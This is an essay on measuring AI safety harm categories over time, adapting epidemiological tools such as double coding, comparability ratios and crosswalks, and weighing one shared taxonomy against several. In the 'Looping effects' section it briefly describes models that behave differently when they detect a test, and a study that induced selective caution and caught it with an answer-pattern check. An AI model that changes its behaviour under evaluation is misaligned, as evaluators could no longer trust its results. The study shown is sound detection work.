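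If a project changes its model and its definitions together, it needs four runs to separate the effects. Suppose language models label the 500 incidents and flag these numbers as fraud:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 118 |
| New model | 110 | 130 |

The new definition adds 18 to 20 incidents, and the new model adds 10 to 12. A project that compared only the old model and definition with the new model and definition would attribute all 30 additional incidents to the definition. MIT plans to relabel the AI Incident Database, changing both the model and its instructions.

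A project can avoid sudden shifts by storing an open model and using it indefinitely, but that model will fall behind newer ones. *PromptOps* (2026) also describes how an unchanged judge can drift from human judgement because users, policies or cases change. Even a frozen labelling model therefore needs to be checked regularly against new human labels.

### Where the medical methods transfer poorly

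Death statistics cover nearly everyone who dies in a country, so a double-coded sample can represent the rest. Benchmark prompts don't represent a population, because their authors write them to fit categories and choose how many to include. Suppose a revision removes fiction from the self-harm category. If 40% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts ask for fiction, the comparability ratio is 0.6. If only 5% of real users' self-harm requests ask for fiction, the ratio for real use is 0.95. Applying the benchmark's ratio to a chatbot's logs would then predict a 40% drop in requests counted as self-harm, when the revision would cause a drop of only 5%.

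Yu and colleagues recommend drawing prompts from real conversations and weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is. They estimate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk during actual use. But real conversations contain private information, and companies rarely share them. The medical methods suit platform logs and incident databases better than benchmarks, although an incident database is also a selective sample.

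Harm categories also differ from causes of death because developers train models on them, so a new category can change the next model. Renaming a cause of death doesn't change the disease. Perspective is an extreme case because researchers used it both to filter training data, in 29 papers found by Hartmann and colleagues, and to evaluate language models, in 61. Perspective wrongly flags African American English more often than other text, so a filter based on it removes more of that text from the training data. Evaluating the resulting model with Perspective can't reveal this mistake.

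Attackers and abusive users adapt too. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining because people invent new slurs and coded language. If scammers reword their messages whenever a filter starts catching them, a comparability ratio based on last year's messages may go out of date faster than the one for Alzheimer's disease did.

AI researchers can run a stored model from two years ago on a new benchmark, whereas epidemiologists can't re-examine a patient as they were in 1990. This helps researchers tell whether results changed because the test changed or because the models did, but only for models that developers keep available.

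### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for the way people change in response to how others classify them. For example, many people made the Asperger's label part of their identity. Such changes can make the classification fit less well, so experts revise it. Hacking contrasted this with quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them.

In AI safety, the loop mostly depends on how developers and attackers react to harm categories. A developer can train a model on a category without the model understanding it. Models that behave differently when they detect a test come closer to Hacking's idea. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the models followed this instruction on only some items, a statistical check for unlikely answer patterns caught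 at least 80% of the cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

The medical comparison can hold even though no laboratory test can confirm that a response is "manipulative". Psychiatry also lacks an independent test for most of its diagnoses. Clinicians diagnose autism, for example, from behaviour and personal history. The CDC's double coding still worked because it only measured how two definitions sorted the same records.

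This reply is convincing for double coding but not for every medical method, because the Rogan–Gladen correction still needs a trusted set of labels to measure error rates. Double coding also cannot show which of two definitions is better, in psychiatry or in AI. The reply does not solve the problems of sampling and adaptation either.

### One standard or several?

A common list of harms would make many of these repairs unnecessary. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses the MLCommons taxonomy for compatibility and reports that many organisations still follow their own definitions, which makes models harder to compare. Linking ten taxonomies through a common list would also take only ten crosswalks, instead of the 45 needed to link every pair directly. Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation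 or social standard. They contrast this with temperature scales, which physicists anchor to fixed points such as the freezing point of water.

The main argument for having several lists is that they serve different purposes. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that general taxonomies lack the detail that particular sectors need. In education, for example, they find that some harms become much more severe. The AI Incident Database accepts several taxonomies, so researchers can study the same events by type of harm or by technical cause.

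A single list could also give every benchmark the same gaps. Yu and colleagues classified 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed as testing only known, predefined risks. They also warn that the severity scales and safety margins they propose could lead to "premature standardization" or help companies appear compliant without becoming safer.

The recommendations mostly standardise how benchmark makers document their choices, and leave the list of harms open. Makers should define each harm, say whose values the definition reflects, and revise it with the communities it affects. If demographic groups disagree about how harmful something is, makers should report the disagreement. Two organisations could follow all this advice and still have different categories, but readers would know how the categories differed.

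A compromise would be a small core of shared categories with stable definitions, to which each organisation adds its own subcategories. Health statisticians already do something similar. US hospitals use a national version of ICD-10 with far more detailed codes than the international one. If each local category fits inside only one core category, analysts can add up the local counts to get comparable totals.

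Someone would have to maintain the core for decades. Hartmann and colleagues note that research grants are too short for this and that no durable funding model exists, though they see MLCommons as a possible template for governance. Agreeing on what belongs in the core may be harder. Most governments could probably accept a shared definition of child sexual abuse material, but they are much less likely to agree on political content, because one government may regard another's harm category as censorship.
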